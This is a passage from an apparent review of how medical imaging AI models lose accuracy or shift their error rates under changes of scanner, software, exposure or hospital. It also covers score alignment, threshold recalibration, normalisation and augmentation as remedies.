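Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) had earlier found similar shifts between missed cases and false alarms in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*. They trained four networks on CheXpert chest radiographs, then changed the gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur of the test images at six levels of severity. The AUROC stayed nearly the same in most cases, but at a fixed threshold the shares of sick and healthy patients flagged often rose or fell together. Islam and colleagues present these shifts as graphs and do not single out one alteration as the worst. The size of the effect depended on the finding, so results for one disease are a poor guide to results for another.

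The two transformers were more robust than the two convolutional networks, but much of that advantage depended on their starting weights. The networks normally started from weights learned on everyday photographs, and when Islam and colleagues started one of the transformers from random weights instead, it became much less robust. Changing the network type may therefore not be enough, although results from the newer bone-age models suggested it might be.

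They also ran the models on unaltered images from a second collection, MIMIC-CXR. For one convolutional network, the AUROC for "no finding" was 0.03 to 0.06 lower than on CheXpert, depending on the patient group. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUROC was the same or up to 0.04 higher.

Results for spinal measurements are more favourable. In scoliosis the spine curves sideways, and doctors measure the curve as the angle between its most tilted vertebrae. In *Deep learning–based automatic measurement of spinal alignment and implant detection*, Nakajima, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate the corners of the vertebrae and calculated the angle from those points. They trained it on 3,652 radiographs from nine hospitals in the United States and Japan and reserved all 542 from a tenth hospital for external testing. For the largest curve, the MAD was 2.8° on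 images from the nine hospitals not used for training and 2.7° on images from the tenth.

Some side-view measurements did become less accurate. The MAD for pelvic incidence, an angle that describes how the spine sits on the pelvis, rose from 3.6° to 4.6°. The MAD for the alignment of the spine where the chest meets the lower back rose from 4.5° to 7.0° in patients who had not yet had surgery. These losses are too large to ignore, but they could come from differences in patients or anatomy as well as equipment.

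Nakajima and colleagues also ran a stress test. They multiplied contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, varied gamma from 0.9 to 1.1, rotated images by up to 10° and added noise. They report the results only in a supplement, and the changes were fairly mild. On an 8-bit scale, a gamma of 0.9 or 1.1 moves a mid-grey of 128 only to about 137 or 120. Training had also included rotations of up to 15° and random changes in brightness, contrast and noise, so the test partly repeated the training conditions, as with the Mayo bone-age model. The brightness shift is harder to interpret because the article doesn't give the intensity scale. Adding 200 would turn most of an 8-bit image white but would be a slight change on a 12-bit scale.

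At the external hospital, 20 measurements across three types of curve were wrong by more than 10°. In 13 of these, the program had chosen different vertebrae from the surgeons, which better images would not have prevented. One such disagreement produced an error of 37.4° for the main chest curve, even though the largest angle in the same image was only 1.5° off.

### Experiments with real exposures

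In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) used a breast phantom to test real changes in voltage and dose without exposing patients. The phantom contained a spiky mass about 16 millimetres across, which breast radiologists considered highly suspicious. The team X-rayed it at four tube voltages, six exposures and three combinations of X-ray target and filter, which shape the energy of the beam. They took five images at each combination of settings, 360 in total. Transpara, a commercial program for finding breast cancer, then scored the suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

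Transpara located the mass in every image taken with automatic exposure and in more than 90% of those taken with manual settings, even though the manual settings ranged far outside normal practice. At very low exposures, the images were noisy and the scores fell. With the tungsten target and an exposure of 10 mAs, each additional kilovolt raised the score by about 2.5 points, or roughly 30 points across the range tested. At 71 mAs, the usual exposure for this phantom, voltage had no detectable effect on the score.

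The surprise came from repeating the same exposure. At the usual clinical settings, five images of an unmoved phantom scored between 33 and 56, with a mean of 42. At about half the exposure, the scores ranged from 36 to 63, with a mean of 51. It would be easy to conclude that the lower exposure raised the score by nine points. But the standard deviations were 9 and 12, so the standard error of the difference is

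√(9²/5 + 12²/5) ≈ 6.7

and a gap of nine points could easily be chance. Without the repeats, the team could have mistaken random variation for an effect of the settings. Alström and colleagues point out that the spread covered several risk categories.

The phantom may exaggerate this instability because it provides only one view of one breast, while Transpara normally combines four views covering both breasts, and because an artificial breast may be an unfamiliar input. The team also left the hospital's image processing unchanged, so the experiment did not test the effect of changing it. Image processing greatly changed sharpness in the phantom tests by Tsalafoutas and colleagues.

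In *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025) X-rayed a chest phantom at 15 combinations of voltage and exposure and measured how noise grew as the dose fell. They then added matching noise to patient radiographs from MIMIC-CXR to simulate a half and a quarter of the original dose. A quarter of the dose means a quarter of the X-rays, which roughly doubles the noise relative to the signal.

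Reducing the X-ray dose had almost no effect on accuracy. The team trained 14 networks, one for each of seven findings at two image sizes, and compared each network's accuracy at the original dose with its accuracy at the two reduced doses. The largest change in AUROC across the 28 comparisons was a fall of 0.014, for pneumonia. This means that in about 14 more of every 1,000 pairs of images, the network scored the image without pneumonia above the one with it. Six of the comparisons were statistically significant, where one or two would be expected by chance, so the effect is probably real but very small. Whether the patient faced towards or away from the X-ray tube affected accuracy more than the dose did.

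Noise probably affected the chest networks much less than the scaphoid network because shrinking the chest radiographs averaged most of it out. The chest networks received the whole chest at 254 by 305 pixels or less. If an original radiograph is 2,540 pixels wide, each input pixel averages about 100 original ones, which cuts random noise to roughly a tenth. Erenstein and colleagues found even smaller changes at the lower of their two resolutions, which is consistent with this explanation. The Taiwanese team added noise after cropping and scaling, so nothing averaged it out. Shrinking would remove little noise from a real scaphoid image anyway, because the bone takes up a small part of the radiograph and its pixels need little shrinking. A real dose cut should therefore affect a network that examines a small structure close to full resolution more than one that receives the whole chest at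 low resolution.

Erenstein and colleagues measured only the AUROC in their chest study, so they could have missed changes in the errors at a fixed threshold. In the study by Islam and colleagues, those errors changed while the AUROC stayed stable.

### The same patients before and after a software update

Shear-wave elastography is an ultrasound technique that sends a small wave through tissue and measures its speed. The wave travels faster through stiff tissue, and breast cancers tend to be stiff. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied an update that widened the range of speeds the software could report. They trained several models on 1,288 patients measured with the original software, then tested the models on 385 patients at another centre whom a physician had measured with both versions.

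This design removes the main doubt about comparisons between hospitals, since the patients were the same. The update changed the data a great deal: the average speed in the first measurement rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. The effect on accuracy differed from model to model:

| Model | AUROC, original software | AUROC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
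| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS, a curve built from straight pieces | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two models improved on data they had not been trained for. The update was meant to separate benign from malignant masses better, and a logistic regression can benefit from that directly because its score rises steadily with the speed. MARS got worse, possibly because pieces of its curve slope the wrong way at speeds that were rare in the training data, although Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation. The drop for MARS was only just significant (p = 0.045), while the two gains were much clearer.

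These are not deep-learning models and use only a few numbers, chiefly the patient's age and the measured speeds, so the results do not carry over directly to networks that read images. They do show that an update can improve the measurement itself and so help a model trained only on data from before the update. Even with a higher AUROC, the old threshold may not be safe. When average speeds rise by 60%, the predicted risks probably rise too, and a fixed threshold would then flag more women with benign masses.

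### MRI scanners the model has never met

The largest losses of accuracy from a real change of equipment are in liver MRI. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) examined models that grade liver scarring from stage 1 to stage 4, which is cirrhosis. The 460 examinations came from three scanners: 157 from a 3-tesla Philips machine, 230 from a 3-tesla Siemens machine, and 73 from a Siemens machine with a weaker magnet (1.5 tesla). In one evaluation, the team trained and tested the models on data from all three scanners. In the other, they trained on two scanners and tested on the third, repeating this for each scanner.

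They chose their main measure, a concordance or C index, before calculating it for any model. It is the proportion of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the patient with more scarring, using every pair of patients who were on the same scanner but at different stages. It has the same scale as the AUROC. Because both patients in a pair were on the same scanner, a model can't raise its C index by identifying scanners whose patients tend to be sicker.

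A deep network scored 0.750 when its training data included scans from the test scanner and 0.646 when they did not. A random forest, a set of decision trees that used 198 hand-designed measurements of the liver's shape, brightness and texture, fell from 0.723 to 0.561. Relative to chance (0.5), the network lost about two-fifths of its ranking ability and the forest lost nearly three-quarters. The two models' scores did not differ significantly when the training data included the test scanner.

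Leaving out a scanner also leaves fewer examinations for training, which could account for some of the loss, but the results for single scanners suggest that it isn't the main cause. The network scored 0.680 on the larger Siemens group after training on the other 230 examinations, but only 0.578 on the Philips group after training on the other 303. The Philips test was also the only one in which the network had no training images from the same manufacturer. That fits an effect of the manufacturer, but three scanners are too few to establish it. The patients also differed, with cirrhosis in 38% of the Philips examinations and in 61% and 52% of those from the two Siemens scanners.

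The result for the weaker Siemens scanner, 0.683, is probably too favourable. The team had used that scanner to check earlier versions of the models, so it had influenced their design. For cirrhosis, the network did better on that scanner when it was left out of training (AUROC 0.717) than when it was included (0.587), which would be strange for a truly new machine.

In an early run, the forest's AUROC for cirrhosis on the weaker Siemens scanner was 0.726 with that scanner in the training data and 0.171 without it, far worse than guessing. Pritha and colleagues traced the gap to a programming error that had cropped the liver out of 115 of the 460 examinations and filled in zeros. On the other two scanners, 74 of the 93 patients with affected scans had cirrhosis, so the forest could learn that zeros meant cirrhosis. On the weaker Siemens scanner, none of the 22 patients with affected scans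 had it. After the correction, the AUROC was 0.568 with the scanner in the training data and 0.519 without it, so the error had caused nearly all of the apparent drop on a new scanner.

The same team repeated the comparison for recognising cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes from four hospitals and found much smaller losses. They trained only a simple classifier on image features from existing networks. With Phikon, a network trained on microscope images, the AUROC was 0.990 for new patients when all hospitals contributed to training and 0.977 for a hospital left out of training. With a newer version, Phikon-v2, it fell from 0.985 to 0.957. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, did slightly better on left-out hospitals (0.877) than on new patients from the training hospitals (0.849), but scored lower than both Phikon versions in both tests.

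### How the losses compare

The studies use different measures, so the rows below do not form a ranking. For example, a drop of five percentage points in accuracy is not equivalent to a drop of 0.05 in AUROC.

| Task | What changed | Effect | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaphoid fracture | Radiograph shrunk to 400 pixels wide | Accuracy 92.0% to 71.9% | Altered copies of 640 radiographs |
| Scaphoid fracture | Strong local contrast enhancement | Sensitivity 91% to 54% | Altered copies of the same radiographs |
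| Chest findings | Gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness, blur | AUROC mostly stable, but error rates at a fixed threshold shifted | Altered copies of two collections |
| Chest findings | Dose cut to a half or a quarter | AUROC changed by 0.014 at most | Simulated noise based on phantom exposures |
| Breast mass | Voltage, exposure, target and filter | Mass located in over 90% of images, with unstable scores | Real exposures of one phantom |
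| Largest spinal curve | Another hospital | MAD 2.8° to 2.7° | External test set |
| Breast cancer from elastography | Software update | AUROC up 0.039 and 0.062, down 0.047 | Same 385 patients, both versions |
| Liver scarring | Unfamiliar MRI scanner | C index 0.750 to 0.646 (network), 0.723 to 0.561 (forest) | Each of three scanners left out in turn |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Unfamiliar hospital | AUROC 0.990 to 0.977 with the best network | Each of four hospitals left out in turn |

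Changes to radiographs are safest when they leave the relevant detail intact at the size the network receives. Converting the images to 8 bits differently barely affected the scaphoid network. Extra noise also had little effect on the chest networks, because shrinking the images to their small input size averages it out. Low resolution and blur are risky when the target is small. MRI seems to be a harder case than radiography, perhaps because conventional MRI values have no fixed physical scale, but that impression rests largely on one set of liver scans.

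### Do altered images predict the effect of a real change?

The scaphoid study contains a small direct test of this. Besides editing its images, the Taiwanese team opened the original files in ordinary viewing programs and took screenshots, as a doctor might when sending a radiograph to a colleague. A screenshot changes the resolution, the display window and the file format all at once. The team also had simple shrunken copies of the same radiographs at similar widths:

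| Image | Accuracy | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot in MicroDicom, 900 pixels wide | 86.3% | 41 | 47 |
| Shrunken copy, 1,000 pixels wide | 86.7% | 38 | 47 |
| Screenshot in MicroDicom, 550 pixels wide | 82.8% | 29 | 81 |
| Shrunken copy, 600 pixels wide | 81.7% | 29 | 88 |
| Screenshot in ImageJ, 600 pixels wide | 78.1% | 35 | 105 |

For the program MicroDicom, shrinking the images was enough to predict both the accuracy and the type of error very closely. For ImageJ, the predicted accuracy was 3.6 points too high, possibly because the team had also set a different contrast range. An artificial alteration can evidently predict the effect of a real change when it reproduces the part that matters, here resolution.

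Equipment changes are harder to imitate because nobody knows beforehand which part of the change matters. Adjusting brightness or contrast would not have predicted the elastography results, since the update changed the measured speeds themselves and two of the three models improved. None of these studies tested a single model with both a stress test and a comparison of the same patients on two machines, which is necessary to find out how closely the two methods agree. Until a study does this, a large loss of accuracy in a stress test is a good reason to investigate a model. A small loss is much weaker evidence that the model will work on a new scanner, because the alterations may have missed whatever makes that scanner different.

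## Why can a model keep its AUROC and still make more errors?

The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. If a new scanner adds the same amount to every patient's score, each sick patient still ranks above the same healthy patients, and the AUROC doesn't change. But a hospital acts on a fixed threshold, and more patients now score above it. Islam and colleagues found a similar pattern on altered chest radiographs.

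### How a small shift changes the errors

Suppose healthy people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sick people's scores follow one with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. The threshold is 1, halfway between the means. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Sensitivity and specificity are then both Φ(1), or 84%, and the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

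If a new scanner adds 0.5 to every score, sensitivity rises to Φ(1.5), or 93%, and specificity falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%. The table shows the results of this shift, and of an equal shift in the other direction, for 10,000 people of whom 1% are sick.

| Change in every score | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Sick people missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900 healthy people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
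| −0.5 | 69% | 93% | 0.92 | 31 | about 660 |
| None | 84% | 84% | 0.92 | 16 | about 1,570 |
| +0.5 | 93% | 69% | 0.92 | 7 | about 3,050 |

With the upward shift, the model detects nine more sick people but raises nearly 1,500 more false alarms, and staff would soon notice the extra work. The downward shift may be more dangerous because it doubles the number of missed cases while reducing the workload, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain.

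Bone-age models produce an age instead of a score, but the limits of the normal range act as thresholds. Suppose the gap between bone age and actual age averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10 months. The limits are then 20 months either way, and 2.3% of children count as advanced. If new processing software adds six months to every estimate, 8.1% count as advanced, even though the children's bone ages stay in the same order.

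### Matching a new scanner's scores to the old ones

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in breast screening in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They trained a standard convolutional network on 12,285 British cases to detect cancer. They then used 3,221 screening cases from Hologic machines to set its threshold at the point where sensitivity equals specificity. Finally, they applied the network, with the same threshold, to images from three other makers' machines.

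The network ranked images about equally well on all four makes, with an AUROC of roughly 0.89, according to the paper's *Peer Review File*. But sensitivity and specificity were no longer equal on any of the three new makes.

The team's remedy, unsupervised prediction alignment, converts the scores and leaves both the network and the threshold alone. It needs no diagnoses, only the network's scores for a reference set of images from the original scanner and an alignment set from the new one. It has three steps:

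1. For every score in each set, work out what share of the set scores no higher. This gives the set's cumulative distribution.
2. Pair the scores that have the same share. If 90% of the reference images score below 0.6 and 90% of the new scanner's images score below 0.8, then 0.8 on the new scanner corresponds to 0.6 on the old one. Straight lines fill the gaps between pairs.
3. Convert each later score from the new scanner in this way before comparing it with the old threshold.

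A model might give five reference images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and five images from a new scanner scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, two of the reference images and three of the new ones are positive. The next patient on the new scanner scores 0.55, which would be positive without alignment. That score is halfway between the second and third new scores, 0.4 and 0.7, so alignment converts it to 0.3, which is halfway between the second and third reference scores, 0.2 and 0.4. The patient's result is then negative.

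The conversion doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't change the AUROC. At each threshold, it keeps the share of flagged images the same as on the old scanner. In breast screening, about 98% of images show no cancer, so this share is almost equal to the false-alarm rate, and keeping it the same brings specificity close to its old value. Sensitivity recovers only if the new scanner changed the scores of cancers in much the same way as the scores of healthy breasts.

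### Results on three makes of mammography machine

The team measured the result with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. For each make, they drew 1,000 cases for alignment and 2,500 others for evaluation, 500 times in all.

| Machine | Country | Cases available | Youden's index before alignment | After alignment |
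|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto (scanner B) | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens (scanner C) | UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE (scanner D) | UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The improvement on scanner B is very large. Before alignment, the index of 0.295 meant that sensitivity and specificity added up to less than 130%, so at least one was below 65%. After alignment, both were about 83%.

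On scanners C and D, alignment also largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but Youden's index barely changed. The index is insensitive to moderate shifts because a gain in one rate offsets a loss in the other. In the bell-curve example, adding 0.5 to every score lowers the index only from 0.68 to 0.62 but nearly doubles the false alarms. A hospital that monitored only this index could miss a change that matters to its patients.

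Alignment also made the scores more accurate as probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of cancer and how often cancer was actually present. It was 0.13 on the reference scanner and 0.29 on an unfamiliar one, where alignment reduced it to 0.14. Moving the threshold instead would have corrected the yes-or-no answers but left the probabilities wrong. But even the reference scanner's gap of 0.13 is large for a disease present in about 2% of images, so the aligned scores are not reliable estimates of a woman's actual risk.

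The method needed only about 250 unlabelled cases (1,000 images) from the new scanner to restore the balance on the mammography machines. A busy screening centre collects that many within days. The method also restored the balance on microscope images of lymph nodes from two unfamiliar hospitals, where the AUROC was about 0.98, and left Youden's index almost unchanged at around 0.86.

In the mammography result, the machines are not the only possible cause of the shift, because all of the scanner B images came from Hungary and all of the others from the UK. When a reviewer raised this in the *Peer Review File*, the team agreed that the two populations might differ but answered that alignment had worked regardless. That is a fair defence of the correction, but it doesn't establish that the Giotto machines caused the problem.

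The team also had a commercial interest in the subject. The paper's affiliations include Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes the breast-screening program Mia, and a conference poster by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) lists the last author, Ben Glocker, as a Kheiron employee. The mammograms are not public, but the team released its code and the model's outputs, so others can check the alignment itself.

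### Software updates, simulated and real

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a hospital that screens 250 women a week on one Hologic machine. From one week onward, they sharpened every image, as an update to the manufacturer's processing software might. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly. When they refitted the alignment every week on the previous two weeks' images, the balance soon returned.

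Because of this schedule, the method still relies entirely on pre-update images in the first week after the update, and on a mixture of old and new images in the second. A hospital that knows the date of an update could avoid this problem by collecting a few hundred new images before relying on the model's output. The team also simulated gradually replacing one scanner with another and adding a second scanner. Alignment kept the balance steady in both cases because the team fitted it separately for each scanner.

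Researchers in Scotland ran Kheiron's Mia retrospectively on 55,916 screening examinations from the Grampian region, taken between 2016 and 2019 on five Hologic machines of the same model. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, but at the threshold the company had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Sensitivity was 97.3% and specificity was 52.7%.

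The company then calculated a threshold for the site from a labelled sample, and a second problem appeared. On four of the machines, the share of women flagged jumped at different dates, each matching that machine's software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women per month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, roughly three times as many.

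The staggered dates make this unusually good evidence, because a change in the women attending or in the staff is unlikely to have followed the upgrade schedule machine by machine. Mia had not changed. The first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed below 10% throughout, and that reader's sensitivity and specificity were slightly higher after the upgrade. The overall AUROC of 0.95 can't establish that Mia ranked examinations as well after the upgrade as before, because fewer than a fifth of the examinations came after it.

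Separate thresholds for the two versions, 0.27 and 0.43, largely solved the problem. On the examinations the company had not used for calibration, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 277 of the 303 cancers detected at screening. The first reader had recalled 5.4% and found 261. With the corrected thresholds, Mia was therefore somewhat more sensitive than one radiologist but gave far more false alarms.

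Calibrating these thresholds required thousands of examinations with known outcomes, and few hospitals could collect that many quickly. Alignment could have provided a provisional correction from unlabelled images, although a regulator may first have to agree to any change in an approved device's output.

### When the disease rate changes too

Alignment relies on the disease being about as common in the new images as in the reference set. If the disease has become more common, more patients should get high scores, but alignment removes the increase as if the scanner had caused it.

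The bell-curve model shows how harmful this can be. Suppose a hospital aligns its scores to the screening population above, where 1% were sick and the model flagged 16.5% of people, and then uses the model in a specialist clinic where 20% are sick. The scanner is the same, so the original threshold of 1 would still give a sensitivity of 84%. But alignment forces the flagged share back to 16.5%, which is equivalent to raising the threshold to about 1.66. Sensitivity falls to 63%, and missed cases among 10,000 patients rise from about 320 to about 730.

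*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) reports the same weakness in microscopy. The researchers trained networks to decide whether a cell in breast-cancer tissue is dividing, then tested each one on a slide scanner that had supplied no training images. They measured F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cells that are dividing. For a small network, keeping the share of cells flagged constant, which is what alignment does at a single threshold, raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.760. In that test, the proportion of dividing cells was about the same as in the training data. When the researchers resampled the cells so that 20% were dividing, the same correction lowered F1 by about 0.04.

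Methods that correct for a change in how common a disease is also failed. They estimate the new frequency from the model's scores, assuming that images of sick and healthy patients look the same as before. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but the small network flagged only 21% because the scanner had lowered its scores. The estimates were even lower, at 4% to 9%, and using them made the results much worse.

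Gao and colleagues propose getting the missing information from a second model. A large network trained on many kinds of tissue is more robust to new scanners but too slow to use on every cell. They run it on a few unlabelled images from the new scanner, then add one constant to the small network's scores so that the two networks agree as closely as possible. With five images, this did about as well as a threshold chosen using the correct labels, and it still worked when the share of dividing cells changed. The approach depends on the large network being right, and it failed with one of the four large networks they tried. All the evidence comes from one collection of 150 tumours and three scanners.

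If the hospital knows how common the disease is, a simpler solution is to resample the reference set to match the new disease rate before aligning, as Roschewitz and colleagues suggest. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tests a related idea on chest radiographs of children. It reports that a threshold set from unlabelled images and an assumed rate of pneumonia raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 0.787 to 0.863. The best possible threshold, chosen using the test labels, gave 0.870. The loss from assuming the wrong rate will vary, and a hospital often has only a rough idea of the rate.

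One reviewer of the alignment method worried that an automatic version would correct the wrong kind of change without anyone noticing. In reply, the team simulated changes in the disease rate and found that alignment moved the scores further when the change was larger. A large correction can therefore signal a shift, but it doesn't identify the cause. The team recommended waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can check whether the patients have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues later worked on telling the causes apart automatically.

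### When the ranking gets worse as well

The same reviewer objected that images from a new machine often lower the AUROC too, which converting the scores cannot repair. The team replied that models often keep their AUROC, as theirs had. Studies published in 2026 support both claims.

*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a system for reading chest radiographs in Thailand that had an average AUROC of 0.994 on data like its training data and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 other hospitals. At the fixed threshold, its average sensitivity at those hospitals was 82%, and its sensitivity for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) was 67%, based on only 118 cases.

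Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, report a more extreme example. They trained a convolutional network on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health and tested it on images from Stanford. Its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs (oedema) fell from 42% to 0.8%, or one of 121 cases, although its AUROC was still above 0.82. For atelectasis, the sensitivity of a transformer trained on the same data rose from 50% to 70%. A model's scores would therefore have needed a separate adjustment for each finding. The hospitals also differed in their patients, in the direction of the X-ray beam and in how doctors had labelled the images, so the equipment was at most part of the cause.

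Both the ranking and the threshold failed in *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries* (Nazim-E-Alam, 2026). The model, which detects pneumonia in children, was trained on 5,824 radiographs taken in Guangzhou, China. Nazim-E-Alam ran it unchanged, with the same threshold, on images from Bangladesh and Vietnam.

| Test images | Number of images | AUROC | Sensitivity |
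|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou (internal test) | Part of the 5,824 | 0.976 | 95.1% |
| Bangladesh | 3,257 | 0.798 | 6.2% |
| Vietnam | 1,077 | 0.742 | 0% |

An extreme threshold exaggerated the collapse in sensitivity. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary by a company that builds imaging software, gives the threshold as 0.9999728, so a child with a score of 0.9999 counted as healthy. Almost all the sick children in Guangzhou scored above the threshold, but slightly lower scores elsewhere were enough to put nearly everyone below it. A lower threshold, also chosen on the Guangzhou images, gave a sensitivity of 69.0% in Bangladesh and 15.9% in Vietnam.

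Nazim-E-Alam next used 163 labelled images from Bangladesh to convert the model's scores into better probabilities. On other images from that collection, sensitivity rose to 88.3%, but specificity was 47.9% and the model flagged 78.5% of all children. These figures imply that about 73% of the children had pneumonia, which mostly explains why the model flagged so many. The problem is the low specificity, because the model flagged more than half of the children without pneumonia.

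A better threshold could not have avoided this. If the scores for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.798 and a sensitivity of 88% imply a specificity of about 50%, very close to the observed result. The same assumption gives a rough upper limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2) on the average of sensitivity and specificity at any threshold, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

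The threshold mattered least in a study of retinal photographs. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) used one of three public collections at a time to train five networks to recognise glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The average AUROC was 0.913 on the collection used for training and 0.702 on the other two. They reset the threshold for each new collection using labels for 10% of its images. The next table compares this result with two earlier ones. The limits in its third column come from the formula.

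| Task and new images | AUROC | Approximate limit | Old threshold | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, IMS Giotto machines | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Childhood pneumonia, Bangladesh | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Glaucoma, other collections | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The last two columns give the average of sensitivity and specificity. The breast-cancer result slightly exceeds its limit because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly. On the Giotto machines, correcting the scores recovered everything possible with the model's ranking. In Bangladesh it recovered most of what was possible, but the limit had fallen from about 0.92 in Guangzhou to 0.72. For glaucoma, the result at the old threshold was already close to the limit, so a large improvement would require a network that ranks the new images better.

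## Why do networks depend on how an image was made, and can training prevent it?

Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks images, so it can't fix poor ranking on images from a new scanner. To fix that, developers have to change the model's input images, its training or the features it computes. The right choice depends on why the scanner affects the model's output.

### Putting pixel values on a common scale

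When one system stores a piece of bone as 120 and another stores it as 164, normalising each image can remove the difference. Developers subtract the image's mean m from every pixel and divide by the image's standard deviation s:

z = (x − m)/s

Suppose a second system stores the same image as ax + b, with a above zero. Its mean is then am + b and its standard deviation is as, so

z' = (ax + b − am − b)/(as) = (x − m)/s = z

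A linear change in brightness or contrast can't affect the network, because the images are identical after normalisation. But if the change multiplies pixel values by a negative number, as when black and white are swapped, every normalised value changes sign, so the software needs a separate check for inverted images.

The cancellation works only if a and b are the same for every pixel, which is not the case with clipping or gamma changes. The table's values come from normalising the three example pixels (soft tissue, thin bone and dense bone) as if they were a complete image.

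| Version | Pixel values | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50, 120, 220 | −1.15, −0.14, 1.29 |
| 1.2x + 20, unclipped | 80, 164, 284 | −1.15, −0.14, 1.29 |
| 1.2x + 20, clipped at 255 | 80, 164, 255 | −1.21, −0.03, 1.24 |
| Gamma 0.5 | 113, 175, 237 | −1.22, 0.00, 1.22 |
| Gamma 2 | 10, 56, 190 | −0.99, −0.38, 1.37 |

All five normalised versions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the value of thin bone changes from −0.14 to 0.00 at one gamma and to −0.38 at the other.

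Edge enhancement also survives normalisation, because it changes each pixel by an amount that depends on its neighbours. For example, a row of six pixels crossing the edge of a bone might have the values 100, 100, 100, 200, 200, 200, which normalisation turns into −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1. Sharpening adds to each pixel the difference between its value and the average of the three pixels centred on it. The row becomes 100, 100, 67, 233, 200, 200, and normalisation gives −0.79, −0.79, −1.32, 1.32, 0.79, 0.79. The step at the edge has grown from 2.0 to 2.6, while the difference between the flat areas has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.6. A filter that responds to edges will therefore respond more strongly than it did to unsharpened training images.

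Normalisation can even create a difference, because a wider black border lowers the radiograph's mean. Adding three black pixels to the original three in the table raises the normalised value of dense bone from 1.29 to 1.90, although the bone's pixel value is still 220. Cropping the image to the hand first, as Deeplasia does, reduces this problem.

### Training on more varied images

If every training image comes from one system, a network can depend on that system's contrast and noise without making more errors in training. Augmentation discourages this by adding copies of the images with altered contrast or noise, because a network that relies on either gets some of those copies wrong.

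The benefit is specific to the alteration. Consider a filter that multiplies two neighbouring pixels by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Brightening both pixels by b changes the output by b(w₁ + w₂), so training on randomly brightened copies pushes w₁ + w₂ towards zero. Weights of 1 and −1 satisfy this. But if each pixel has random noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the output has a standard deviation of

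σ√(w₁² + w₂²)

which is 1.41σ for this filter and 0.71σ for one that averages the two pixels with weights of 0.5. The filter that ignores brightness passes on twice as much noise. A real network has millions of weights and can learn to cope with both changes, but training on brightness alone does nothing to teach it about noise.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested DinoBloom, a family of networks trained on microscope images of blood cells. Artificial changes to the stain hardly affected DinoBloom's performance, but it performed much worse on real images from another scanner. The largest version's F1 score, averaged over five types of white blood cell, fell from 0.997 on new images from the collection used to train the classifier to 0.552 on a collection from a Metafer scanner.

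Images from more hospitals include changes that nobody thought to simulate. Ordinary training pools these images and minimises the average error, which can hide a serious failure. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One has an error of 0.3 at every site. The other has no error at half of the sites and an error of 0.5 at the rest. Ordinary training chooses the second model because its average error is only 0.25, even though at half of the sites it would answer a yes-or-no question no better than guessing.

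Many "domain generalisation" methods, which treat each hospital or scanner as a domain, are meant to prevent such outcomes. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the first network's features, and adjusts the first network to make those predictions fail. CORAL makes the averages and correlations of the features match across domains. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is meant to learn features for which the same classifier is the best in every domain.

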